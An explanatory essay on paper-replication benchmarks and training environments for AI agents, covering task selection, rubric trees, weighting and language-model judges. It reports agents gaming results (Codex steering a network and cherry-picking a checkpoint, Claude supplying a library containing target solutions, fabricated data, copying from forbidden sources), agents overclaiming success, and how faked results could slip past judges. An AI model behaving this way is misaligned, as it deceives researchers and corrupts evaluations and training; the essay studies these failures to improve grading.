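# Paper-replication environments for AI agents, graded by rubrics and language-model judges

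## What a paper-replication environment is and why people build one

In a paper-replication environment, an AI agent receives a published machine-learning paper and must rebuild the work and reproduce its results. The agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line. A second language model grades the attempt against a list of criteria. Developers use the grade to measure how much AI research the agent can do, or to train it to do that research better.

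*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, contains twenty tasks of this kind. In one, the agent must replicate a 2024 conference paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update. In OpenAI's own runs, the agent had twelve hours, the paper, some clarifications from its authors, and a machine with one graphics processor. It could browse the web but not open the authors' code. It had to produce a repository (a folder of code) with a script that runs all the experiments. The grading system copies the folder to a clean machine and runs the script there, to distinguish results the code produces from results the agent merely wrote into a file. A grading model then checks the work against a list of criteria. For this paper, these include whether the code for generating certain predictions exists, whether the evaluation ran and recorded its scores,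 and whether the scores drop when the agent removes a particular term from the forecasting method, as they did for the authors.

In such an environment, the *task* defines what the agent receives and what it may do. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, and the *submission* is the code, outputs and documents it produces. The *rubric* is the list or tree of grading criteria. In a tree, broad goals branch into narrower ones, and each criterion at the bottom is a *leaf*, graded pass or fail. The *judge* is the language model that does the grading. Its verdicts determine the *replication score*, the weighted share of rubric credit that the submission earns, from 0 to 100%. A *reward* is a number that a training algorithm teaches the agent to increase.

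Researchers use "replication" and "reproduction" loosely, and some use one word for both. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) call a result reproducible if running the authors' code with the right command yields it, and replicable if someone who has only the paper can write the code from scratch, run new experiments and get the same result.

### How a grade can train a model

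In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices behind high-scoring attempts become more probable. Nobody has to write out a correct answer first, which matters for replication because a correct answer would be an entire research codebase.

A score of 40% might be excellent on one paper and poor on another, so the training algorithm needs a baseline. Some methods train a second large model, the critic, to supply it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of outputs for the same question and calculates the baseline from their scores, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

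Suppose four rollouts on one paper earn 20, 30, 40 and 50%, for an average of 35%. Training then makes the agent more likely to act as it did in the two rollouts above the average and less likely to act as it did in the two below. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), similarly describes the model as becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. If all four rollouts earn 35%, the agent learns nothing from that paper in that round. Training uses only the differences within the group, so it matters a great deal whether the judge ranks rollouts of the same paper correctly.

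### Why a program cannot simply check the answer

In mathematics or competitive programming, a short program can score the work by comparing an answer or running tests. Replication mostly can't be scored this way, partly because authors leave so much out of their papers. Edward Raff tried to replicate 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 162, as he recounts in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that papers tend to present a polished story, omitting intermediate steps and scattering details such as data preparation across appendices and code. Two competent people will fill those gaps differently and organise their code differently, so one person's code would fail tests written for the other's.

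Comparing final numbers does not solve the problem either, because a matching result can come from the wrong method. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases, including two that a check on the output alone could have passed. One task concerned a 2002 figure showing that a small neural network can learn to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed to converge, OpenAI's coding agent Codex used the network's starting values and extra training objectives to steer it towards the desired behaviour, then selected a saved version that happened to show the result. The other task tested whether skills that an agent picks up by exploring carry over to new problems, but Claude supplied a ready-made skill library containing solutions to the target problems.

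An agent can also run a faithful experiment and get a result outside the permitted margin. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one fixed number to match for each of 100 papers, and this happened in 76 of the 400 attempts. Without human attempts for comparison, the researchers could not tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault and how many came from random variation or different hardware. The agents' own reports could not replace a grader, since agents reported success on 128 runs and the judge confirmed 73 successes in all.

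So a grader has to read the code and the logs and decide whether the experiment was the right one. Human experts can do this, but Starace and colleagues found that grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours, which is why people use language models as judges.

### How much of the original work the agent receives

Designers can make grading easier by giving the agent more of the original work. Falck and colleagues describe this as a trade-off with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

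*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, together with their code and data. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as what test accuracy a network reached after ten rounds of training. The researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand, and a program checks whether the agent's answers fall within the range predicted from those runs, so no judge is needed.

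This is a fairly tidy form of reproduction from supplied code. Siegel and colleagues wanted to test agents, not papers, so they kept only papers whose code they could run. They also required the code to finish within 45 minutes. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, criticise the resulting bias towards projects that already work. An agent can also earn full marks without understanding the method if it gets the code running and finds the right line of output.

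Agents can now solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. In 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest ones. In December 2025, the developers declared the benchmark finished in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% under the automatic grader and 95% after they corrected the grading by hand. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then examined agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a file that already contained the answer. On their repaired 39-task version, the top agent scores 100% and several others score 97.4%.

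The repairs show that program-based grading, though easier than using a judge, can still be wrong. The original grader had penalised tiny rounding differences and rejected valid answers that agents reached by an unexpected route. These errors would have been hard to notice while agents were failing most of the tasks anyway.

Nadgir and colleagues' results also suggest that agents succeed less often when they abandon the authors' code than when they repair it. Agents that diagnosed a fault and repaired the supplied code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote the work from scratch succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was about the same on papers where agents had tried both approaches.

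A middle group of benchmarks deletes pieces of the authors' working repository and has the agent restore them. ResearchCodeBench, which Hua and colleagues published in 2025, grades the restored code with unit tests, small programs that compare a function's output with a known answer. Unit tests are feasible here because the surrounding code determines what the missing function must take in and return. But code can depart subtly from the paper's method without failing any test, so in *LMR-BENCH*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote around three test cases for each of 28 tasks and added a language-model judge.

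EXP-Bench, by Kon and colleagues, withholds more from the agent. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and a repository without the relevant scripts, and it may not open the paper. It has to design the experiment as well as write the code. A judge compares the design, code and conclusion with the originals, and a separate check tests whether the code runs. Agents from early 2025 scored 20 to 35% on individual aspects such as design or implementation, but got everything right, with code that ran, on only 0.5% of tasks.

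Kim and colleagues varied how much code was missing, removing between one and five functions at a time from the repositories of four papers. They also deleted the numerical results from the papers' text. An attempt passed if all its results came within 5% of those from the original code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best model, passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. Current agents would surely do better than these old rates.

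The same experiment produced a second finding, about the design itself, that I think is more lasting. With one function missing, the paper hardly mattered. An agent running on GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, the agent failed completely without the paper. A benchmark that masks a single function therefore largely tests code completion, and starts to test understanding of research only as more of the code is removed.

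Some environments, including PaperBench and Replica, give the agent only the paper. In Replica, a set of tasks from Falck and colleagues, the agent has to regenerate a figure that has been blanked out of the paper. In both environments, the agent must interpret the text, settle whatever the authors left open, write all the code and run it. This is replication in the full sense. It is also the hardest kind to grade, because the agent can structure its work in any way, and the score is only as meaningful as the rubric and the judge.

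Agents also did worse on papers with fewer released materials. Salunkhe and colleagues grouped their 100 papers by what had been released. The best agent in each group matched the target result on 41% of papers with code, data and trained model weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Missing code may not explain the whole drop, because the groups contained different papers and each agent had only one attempt. The researchers also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and the strongest agents available would probably score higher. Still, 41% with everything supplied is far below the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench. The gap may be partly due to weaker agents and partly due to CORE-Bench's selection of short, reliable code.

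### What the environments are for

People first built paper-replication environments to measure how well AI agents can do AI research. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that agents will automate this research, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence on whether they can to be limited. Replication is convenient to measure because it involves much of a researcher's practical work and has a known result to grade against. Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out how those companies will handle increasingly capable models. They were concerned that models able to replicate new techniques, and then improve on them, could make AI development too fast for people to assess the risks.

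Another, more everyday motive is to find out which published results hold up. Hugging Face and AlphaXiv organised an effort to have coding agents check the major claims of every paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, they did so because many papers come without code or with claims that are hard to reproduce.

Training is the newer use. Falck and colleagues used Replica to train an agent called Faraday with a version of GRPO. They argue that filling in what a paper leaves out draws on the same skills as designing an original experiment, much as many human researchers begin by replicating others' results. If they are right, the published literature offers a huge amount of practice in a skill that agents still lack. When Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, the agents completed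 all the engineering but made little progress on the questions.

A grade used for training also needs to be harder to fool than one used only for measurement, because training gradually pushes an agent towards whatever raises the reward. That may include work that the judge accepts as a replication but isn't one. Raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

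The value of these environments for either purpose depends on three questions that are still partly open: whether rubric credit means the agent obtained the paper's result, what an agent learns when the judge is wrong, and whether practice on known results makes an agent better at finding new ones.

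## Choosing the papers and setting the rules

Before a replication can be graded, the environment's builders must decide which papers the agent will work on, how much of each it must rebuild and what help it may use. The builders of PaperBench and Replica made nearly opposite decisions. OpenAI's researchers spent weeks on each of PaperBench's twenty papers, working with one of the paper's authors. Replica's builders used software to generate its 310 tasks, which people then checked.

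| | PaperBench | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20, from one 2024 conference | 100, from 1990 to 2026 |
| Target | The paper's main experiments | One figure |
| Time | 12 hours in OpenAI's runs | 60 minutes |
| Hardware | One A10 graphics processor | One-seventh of an H200, a much larger processor |
| Clarifications from the authors | Yes | No |
| Internet | Open, except for blacklisted sites | Open, but the original paper and code based on it are off limits |
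| Check that results are real | Fresh run of the agent's script | Judge inspects the code, its history and the agent's log |

### Which papers to include

PaperBench draws on papers selected for talks or spotlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Starace and colleagues first had GPT-4o filter out papers that were pure theory, required experiments on several networked machines, depended on closed models or newly collected human data, or were too vague to replicate. They then read a random selection of the remaining papers and asked 42 authors for help, of whom 20 agreed.

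These filters are sensible, but they limit what we can conclude from a score. The researchers also dropped papers if at least three-quarters of the authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, such as commercial labs. PaperBench therefore probably leaves out much of the large-scale industrial research that people have in mind when they ask whether AI could speed up AI development.

Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers so that human experts could assess the attempts more easily. Replica has 242 training tasks from machine-learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and chemistry. This split lets the researchers test an agent on fields it did not train on.

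*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, has the most demanding selection process. It contains 30 papers from more than 20 research groups at Peking University. Before a paper could become a task, experts reproduced its main results with their own code, and another expert checked their work. The computation also had to finish within a few hours.

Qiu and colleagues knew that every result was obtainable, so they could base 60% of the score on how closely the agent's numbers matched. When an agent failed, they could also be fairly sure that the agent was at fault. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34%, and no agent scored above 90% on every aspect of any task. Few builders could use this method at Replica's size, though, because experts must complete every task before an agent tries it.

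### A whole paper or a single figure

Replicating a whole paper tests more of a researcher's job. In PaperBench, agents have to replicate as many of the paper's core contributions as they can, so they must decide which experiments matter most and how to divide their time. Experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count.

Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt with OpenAI's o1 model cost $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for one attempt at each of the twenty papers, excluding grading. That is affordable for an occasional test, but training the agent Faraday on Replica took 659 updates with 80 attempts each, which would have cost about $21 million at $400 an attempt.

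Each task in Replica is to replicate one results figure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images, finds every results plot in the main text along with its caption and draws a box around each plot. A second check sends faulty boxes back for repair. The software then permanently removes the plot from the PDF. The agent gets the altered paper and the caption, while the judge also gets the original figure. Each paper yields one to 13 tasks, with a median of two.

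Falck and colleagues inspected every task by hand and discarded those where part of the figure was still visible, the plot did not show results, or the caption was wrong. They still missed some errors, and had to fix the captions in 17% of tasks before the last stage of training. Caption errors matter here because the caption is the main statement of what the agent should produce.

Falck and colleagues estimate that the automatic approach could draw 36,000 tasks a year from three leading machine-learning conferences. But each task covers less of a paper's argument, which usually rests on several experiments. An agent can regenerate one figure without learning whether the method holds up in the other experiments.

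A target can be as small as a single claim. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 such claims, mostly numerical, from ten papers. For some claims, the agent works mainly from the paper and publicly available tools. For others, it also receives custom code, trained models or data. For a third group, it receives the finished output of a simulation and only has to analyse it. The best agent succeeded on 53% of claims, and agents did worst when they had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper's text alone. Evidently, a narrow target doesn't make a task easy if the agent still has to work out a long procedure.

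### Full scale or scaled down

Replica limits each attempt to an hour on a seventh of a processor, which is too little for many of the experiments behind its figures. The limit exists mainly because training needs so many attempts. At Replica's settings, the 80 attempts in one training update take up to about 11 processor-hours. In a separate test of full-scale replication, Falck and colleagues allowed up to eight hours on eight processors, and 80 attempts of that size would take 5,120 processor-hours.

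The researchers also think the limit is useful in itself. An agent that has to shrink an experiment must work out which parts are essential, and they consider running quick, minimal experiments a valuable research skill. They ask the agent to run the most faithful smaller version that fits, perhaps with a smaller model, fewer training steps or fewer repetitions, and to explain clearly what it changed. Agents lose credit if they shrink an experiment that would have fitted at full size.

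Scaling down an experiment can remove the effect being replicated. A Replica task based on Toolformer, a method for teaching language models to use external tools, concerns a figure in which models with more than a billion parameters learn to use the tools well. An agent that tested only smaller models to save time would miss this effect. Simplification can also make success too easy. When Falck and colleagues showed some of Faraday's replications to the original papers' authors, one commented that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

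A reasonable rule for scaling down an experiment is to preserve whatever property the figure tests and cut breadth instead, by using fewer games, examples or repetitions. Claude Opus 4.8 put this rule in the instructions for Codex, which it repeatedly rewrote after studying Codex's attempts. The rewritten instructions hardly improved Codex's scores, possibly because the rule is hard to apply.

PaperBench sets no limit on computing power and does not ask agents to scale down the experiments. But in OpenAI's runs, the agents' final scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, though they were allowed 12 hours. Hardly any of these papers' full experiments could run that quickly, so the agents of early 2025 were presumably leaving work out or scaling it down.

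### How much to clarify

Papers omit details, and a builder can supply them or leave the agent to work them out. PaperBench supplies them in an addendum to each paper, which contains clarifications from the paper's authors and marks some parts of the paper as out of scope. Where necessary, the judge gets a second addendum with reference information that the agent never sees.

This makes comparisons between agents fairer, since a low score might otherwise only mean that an agent guessed a setting differently from the authors. But it depends on authors who will answer questions, and it removes some of the uncertainty that makes replication a test of judgement. Replica agents get no such help, which fits the view of Falck and colleagues that filling the gaps is the skill worth training.

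Qiu and colleagues accepted only papers that explain their methods in enough detail to stand alone, and then told the agent exactly which outputs, file formats and input values they wanted. Huang and colleagues had experts turn guidance from the original authors into a step-by-step procedure, which they showed to the judge but not to the agent. This helps the judge recognise a missing step. But Huang and colleagues also observe that results in their field often depend on choices that papers rarely document, so an agent could lose marks for failing to guess a choice that the paper leaves out.

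### Making sure the agent ran the experiment

An agent that has read the paper usually knows which results it is supposed to find, and it could type them into a file. Qiu and colleagues caught agents fabricating data to satisfy the required output format.

PaperBench's main defence is to rerun the agent's script, reproduce.sh, on a clean machine. Only files that the script creates or changes during that run can count as evidence of a result. A submission without the script gets no credit for running experiments or matching results.

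The instructions explain the idea with an imaginary paper whose only finding is that "strawberry" contains three r's. A good submission has a program that counts the r's, a script that runs it, and an output file from that run containing the number 3.

The fresh run catches results that were left over from earlier or edited by hand. It does not catch a program that simply prints the paper's numbers, since that program will print them on the new machine too, so someone has to read the code. PaperBench's judge reads the code when grading the implementation, but when grading whether a result matches, it is given the script, the log, the documentation and the outputs without the rest of the source code. A submission with a faked result could therefore still get credit for the match even if it loses credit for the code.

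Replica has no separate rerun. Agents must save successive versions of their work, and the judge receives the whole workspace, its history and a log of the agent's actions. The judge has ten minutes to investigate and can run the code itself. It can therefore see more clearly how the agent obtained the figure, but it can't repeat an hour of experiments in that time.

### Internet access and forbidden sources

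Agents need the internet for tasks such as downloading datasets, trained models and software, but they can also use it to find the authors' code. PaperBench has a blacklist for each paper, covering the authors' repository and other online replications. After the runs, a simple program searches the agents' logs for the listed addresses, and a person reviews any matches.

Starace and colleagues found that agents had used forbidden sources in 10 of 646 runs, and set those scores to zero. Six of the ten runs were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none were by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1, the two strongest agents in the study. The rate of about 1.5% is low, but it is a minimum, because a text search for listed addresses would miss copies of the code hosted elsewhere. In training, even occasional copying would be harmful, because a copied solution could earn a high reward and make the agent more likely to copy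 again.

Replica relies on instructions and the judge to prevent copying. Agents may not look up the original paper or use code written specifically for it, although they may use code from the papers it cites. Falck and colleagues point out that removing the figure makes cheating easier to detect, because an agent must download the original to copy it, and the download appears in the log.

Other builders restrict access more tightly. PRBench agents work in an isolated environment where the paper is their only source of information. Huang and colleagues removed links that might lead to answers, although they had not seen any agent follow one. Isolation is the safest option, but it works better for physics simulations, which can often generate their own data, than for machine-learning experiments that start from a public dataset or a trained model. For those experiments, the builder would have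 to download in advance everything the agent might reasonably need.

### Old, famous papers or new ones

Blocking websites doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and its training data may include the papers in a benchmark and their authors' repositories. Researchers call this contamination. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought it probably didn't affect PaperBench, because the papers were so recent, but they warned that it might affect later models.

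GPT-5.5's knowledge runs to December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8's training data to January 2026, well after PaperBench's papers appeared, so both models may have seen the authors' code in training. A memorised repository could help a great deal, but it would not be a complete solution, since the authors' code often covers only part of the paper and lacks the required script.

Replica includes much older work, such as the papers that introduced dropout and the Adam optimiser, two standard techniques for training neural networks. Falck and colleagues accept that models were trained on some of these papers but do not regard this as a problem, because they want to study the process of replication, and nobody recorded the original researchers' process for models to memorise. Many of the original experiments also ran with very different amounts of time and computing power.

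This is a good answer to the worry that a model remembers the figure, but a weaker one to the worry that it remembers how to do the work. People have explained and reimplemented dropout many times, so a model has much less to figure out there than in a paper from last month.

Every agent that Falck and colleagues tested did worse on more recent papers. The researchers suggest that models have read less about new papers, and that new experiments use more computing power and are therefore harder to scale down well. Both explanations are plausible, and Replica's scores can't separate them. Changing a paper's result is a better test of whether agents rely on memory. For ten papers, the researchers had Claude rewrite the text, caption and target figure so that the experiment used different data or reached a different conclusion, which makes remembering the published result much less useful.

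A builder could also keep adding papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. But a new paper's results may be wrong. Replica's famous papers carry less of that risk because other researchers have had years to test and build on most of them.

### When the published result does not hold

If an agent implements the method correctly, runs a fair experiment and gets a different result from the paper, it should report its result, the conditions it changed and how likely it is that its own errors or the smaller scale caused the difference. It should be slow to conclude that the paper is wrong. Falck and colleagues note that Faraday failed to replicate several results they are confident the original researchers obtained rigorously and reported honestly.

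PaperBench would give only partial credit to an agent that honestly replicated a paper whose main result is false. The agent could earn all the credit for writing and running the code, but the criteria for results require agreement with the paper. An agent that adjusted the experiment until the expected pattern appeared might score 100%. The selection process offers little protection against including papers with false results, because Starace and colleagues required enough detail for someone to attempt a replication but did not require anyone to have succeeded.

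Replica is more forgiving in that its sample rubrics allow credit for openly reporting a mismatch. One allows full marks for the scientific claim if the difference comes from scaling down and the agent clearly says so. After 24 rounds of studying Codex's attempts and the judge's feedback, Claude included this advice in the rewritten instructions: "An honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match." This holds only if the judge notices that the match is manufactured. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of less famous papers would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate.

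The original Adam paper has a figure showing that leaving out a correction step can make training unstable. In one version rewritten by Falck and colleagues, the step is unnecessary. If the original finding is right and the experimental conditions are the same, a careful agent should contradict the paper it has been given. Falck and colleagues never compared the judge with human graders on these tasks, so a high score might mean that the agent reported the conflict honestly, or that it found a way to draw the expected figure.

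*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) includes failed replications in its test. It uses 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate in a US research programme called SCORE. Each team set its criteria for success in advance, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty studies met the criteria and 19 did not.

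"Replication" here means, as in social science, repeating a study's method on new data. The agent searches for suitable data, plans and runs the analysis, and decides whether the claim met the criteria. In the easier version of the task, the agent also receives code. To stop a failed search from ruining the later stages, the researchers supply the data for the analysis and allow internet access only during the search.

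An agent that always agreed with the paper would be right 51% of the time. GPT-5 was right 77% of the time and OpenAI's o3 67%, even though both scored about 95 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis. Code can also run without errors and still give the wrong answer. This happened when one agent, translating an analysis into another programming language, fixed a crash by loading the wrong data file. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a judge that only checked whether the code ran would miss them.

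Nguyen and colleagues count an inconclusive answer as wrong, so an agent that could not complete the analysis scores better by guessing than by saying so. This rule is tolerable in a test, where it keeps the scores simple, but as a training reward it would teach the agent to bluff. A training environment would need to give some credit for a well-supported "cannot tell", though not so much that agents stop attempting the difficult cases.

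In AutoMat, Huang and colleagues also allow a negative answer by asking the agent for evidence that supports or undermines each claim. But they chose claims that support the papers' main findings and had the authors' guidance on reproducing them, so most of the claims are probably sound and an agent that guesses "supported" would usually be right. PRBench admits only results that experts have already obtained, so it cannot test whether an agent would report a negative result honestly.

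A machine-learning version of ReplicatorBench would need papers whose results are known not to hold, and identifying them takes a lot of work. One place to look would be the 93 papers that Edward Raff failed to replicate, out of 255 he tried. But other people would also have to try to replicate each of those papers, because a single failure can't show whether the fault lies with the paper or with the person trying to replicate it.

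## Writing the rubric

After choosing a paper and a target, builders have to define what counts as a replication in terms a judge can check. In PaperBench, people broke each paper down into pass-or-fail criteria, with nearly 2,000 in the longest rubric. Replica has five broad criteria, which the judge grades on a scale, and a language model fills in the details for each task.

### Dividing a paper into leaves

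A PaperBench rubric is a tree with a single statement at its root, such as "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." The next level might have one node, or entry, for each contribution. Lower levels narrow these down to particular models, datasets and settings. Starace and colleagues built the trees so that a submission that satisfies all of a node's children also satisfies the node, which means the judge only has to grade the leaves.

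The rubric for a paper on functional reward encoding, a reinforcement-learning method, shows how finely a rubric can divide the requirements. A node below the root covers implementing the necessary methods. The nodes beneath it narrow to the model's architecture, then its encoder-decoder network, then the encoder alone. A leaf under the encoder requires the code to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

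The researchers kept dividing the criteria until they thought an expert familiar with the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. This gave them 8,316 leaves across the twenty papers. Small criteria make it possible to score an incomplete attempt and easier for the judge to make each decision. Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable judges will need less detailed rubrics, so some of this detail probably reflects the weakness of early-2025 models.

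The order of a node's children roughly indicates which criteria depend on which, since requirements for results come after requirements for the code. But the tree doesn't record the exact dependencies, and scoring doesn't account for them, so a result can earn credit even if the code behind it fails. Starace and colleagues suggest adding a dependency graph. A builder could then withhold credit for a result unless the relevant code and run had also passed, which would reduce the reward for faking results. But wrongly failing one code leaf would then cancel the credit for everything that depends on it.

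### Code, execution and results

PaperBench rubrics have three types of leaf. The leaves shown below come from the rubric for the paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget.

- Code Development leaves cover whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. One begins "Code has been written to generate predictions on the test set" and goes on to name the dataset, the model and the scoring rule. The judge sees the documentation, the source code and the reproduce.sh script.
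- Execution leaves cover whether a particular step happened when the script ran. One requires that the code for evaluating a version of the forecasting method "has been executed and the F1-scores have been recorded" (F1 is a common measure of accuracy). The judge sees the same files as for Code Development, plus the log of the run.
- Result Match leaves cover whether the run produced evidence of a result in the paper. One requires the scores to show that removing a term from the method "reduces the average F1-score for all model, dataset and fine-tuning setups". The judge sees the documentation, the script, the log and the output files, but not the rest of the source code.

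Starace and colleagues wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improved, so they gave credit for the earlier steps of a replication as well as for matching the results. Replication means matching the results, but Result Match leaves are the hardest to pass. If a rubric contained only those leaves, an agent that wrote and ran most of the experiments without matching any result would score zero.

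They also considered the opposite extreme, a rubric with only Code Development leaves. In principle this would be enough, because running completely correct code should produce the paper's results if the paper is right. But nobody can be sure that a large body of code is correct just by reading it.

Only about 7% of the leaves concern results. The researchers' counts for each paper add up to 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and 566 Result Match leaves. The share of Result Match leaves ranges from 22 of 1,963 in one rubric to 71 of 172 in another. These counts don't measure how much of the score depends on results, because the leaves carry different weights.

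### How weights turn leaves into a score

Every node has a weight, which expresses its importance relative to the other nodes under the same parent. The weight isn't meant to reflect how hard the work is. A passed leaf scores 1 and a failed leaf 0. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the replication score.

In an invented paper's rubric, the main experiment has a weight of 3, and an ablation, which removes part of a method to see whether that part matters, has a weight of 1. The main experiment's leaves have weights of 2 for code, 1 for execution and 1 for the result. The ablation's leaves have weights of 1 for code, 1 for execution and 2 for the result.

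Suppose an agent writes correct code for both experiments but runs only the main one, and its numbers don't match the paper's. It passes both code leaves and the execution leaf for the main experiment. The main experiment scores (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 and the ablation scores 1 / 4 = 0.25. The replication score is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 = 62.5%, although the agent has replicated none of the results. If it had also run the ablation and again failed to match the paper, it would have scored 68.75%.

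The same submission can get almost any score under different weights:

| Weighting | Score |
|---|---|
| As above | 62.5% |
| Main experiment and ablation count equally | 50% |
| Results carry half the weight within each experiment | 43.75% |
| Results carry 80% of the weight within each experiment | 17.5% |
| Only results count | 0% |
| Only code counts | 100% |

The last row corresponds to PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the Code Development leaves and never runs the code. This submission would get a perfect score on it.

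Two submissions can also get the same score for different achievements. A second agent might write the main experiment's code but never run it, and complete the smaller ablation, including its result. It would score 0.5 on the main experiment and 1 on the ablation, for a total of (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 62.5%. Unlike the first agent, which replicated no results, it would have replicated the ablation's result.

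Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of the two agents. If the experiments count equally, the second agent leads by 75% to 50%. If the main experiment counts nine times as much as the ablation, the first leads by 70% to 55%. The weights therefore help determine which behaviour the agent learns in training with GRPO.

No calculation can supply the correct weights. Starace and colleagues asked the papers' authors what was important, which seems the best available approach, but they acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid. If the builder reports a score for each of the three leaf types alongside the overall replication score, readers can see how much of the credit came from results.

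### What a handwritten rubric costs

Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric, and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the replicated paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. The process took weeks and many tens of hours of work per paper. Starace and colleagues found writing the rubrics the most time-consuming part of building the benchmark, and they had trouble training others to write rubrics of the same quality.

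The finished trees range from 94 nodes, for a paper on generative models, to 2,551, for a paper on training neural networks to solve physical equations. In the larger tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are Execution leaves, which check that individual runs took place. So a longer rubric doesn't necessarily mean that the paper makes more claims or that its results are harder to obtain.

PaperBench's main score is a simple average over papers, so each paper counts equally regardless of the size of its rubric tree. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves, and on average each affects the benchmark score about 28 times as much as a leaf in the largest. A grading mistake can therefore matter far more on one paper than on another.

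An organisation can put this much work into a test of twenty papers, but training needs far more tasks. Even if an expert could write a rubric for a single figure in one day, covering Replica's 310 tasks would take more than a year of working days, and the far larger set that its builders hope to generate would be impossible to cover this way.

### Can models write the rubrics?

Starace and colleagues tried using models such as o1 to write rubrics. The models were very good at explaining and summarising papers, but they could not reliably produce a whole rubric, even after extensive work on the prompts. People also found the long, complicated drafts hard to review, which reduced the time saved. The researchers thought it more promising for people and models to work together, or for models to criticise existing rubrics.

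More than a year later, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question systematically for paper replication in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* They converted rubrics into checklists and had two models generate their own versions under four settings, some of which added to the basic procedure. They then measured how similar the generated criteria were in meaning to those in the reference rubrics, and whether grading with the generated rubrics led to similar scores.

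The augmented settings brought the scores substantially closer to those from the reference rubrics, and the best setting came close to the human baseline, but the criteria became only modestly more similar. For a reward, agreement on scores matters more, since two people could divide up the same paper differently and still agree on which attempt was better. But mistakes can cancel out in the total, such as a missing criterion for the main result and an overly strict criterion for the code. I would want to see agreement on individual results before using a generated rubric to determine what an agent had replicated.

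Hong and colleagues also found that the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, poorly adapted to the paper's field and biased towards high scores. The last problem would inflate a benchmark score. It matters less in training if every rollout gains equally, but it can still shrink the differences between rollouts. Suppose four rollouts deserve 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and half the rubric's weight goes to easy criteria that all four pass. Their scores become 60, 65, 70 and 75%. The gaps are half as large, so a smaller judging error is enough to reverse the order of two rollouts.

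Generated rubrics can also be far too strict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a test on written reports, outside paper replication, in which a set of six handwritten checks passed 95.8% of the correct reports and a set of twelve generated checks passed 4.2%. Both sets rejected every flawed report. Nearly all the generated checks that rejected correct reports required something that was not part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A replication rubric would have the same flaw if it required an experiment outside the task.

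Much of the strictness came from requiring a report to pass every check. On a related set of reports, allowing one failure raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the same verdicts on the individual checks. PaperBench's weighted average also limits the effect of an unreasonable leaf, because a submission that fails it loses only that leaf's share of the score. The harm that one unreasonable check can do is a good reason to be cautious about strict dependency rules, particularly if a model wrote the rubric.

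*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, argues that models misjudge which criteria matter when they write rubrics, and that extra computation during writing does not fix this. It also argues that a bad rubric may do more harm than having none.

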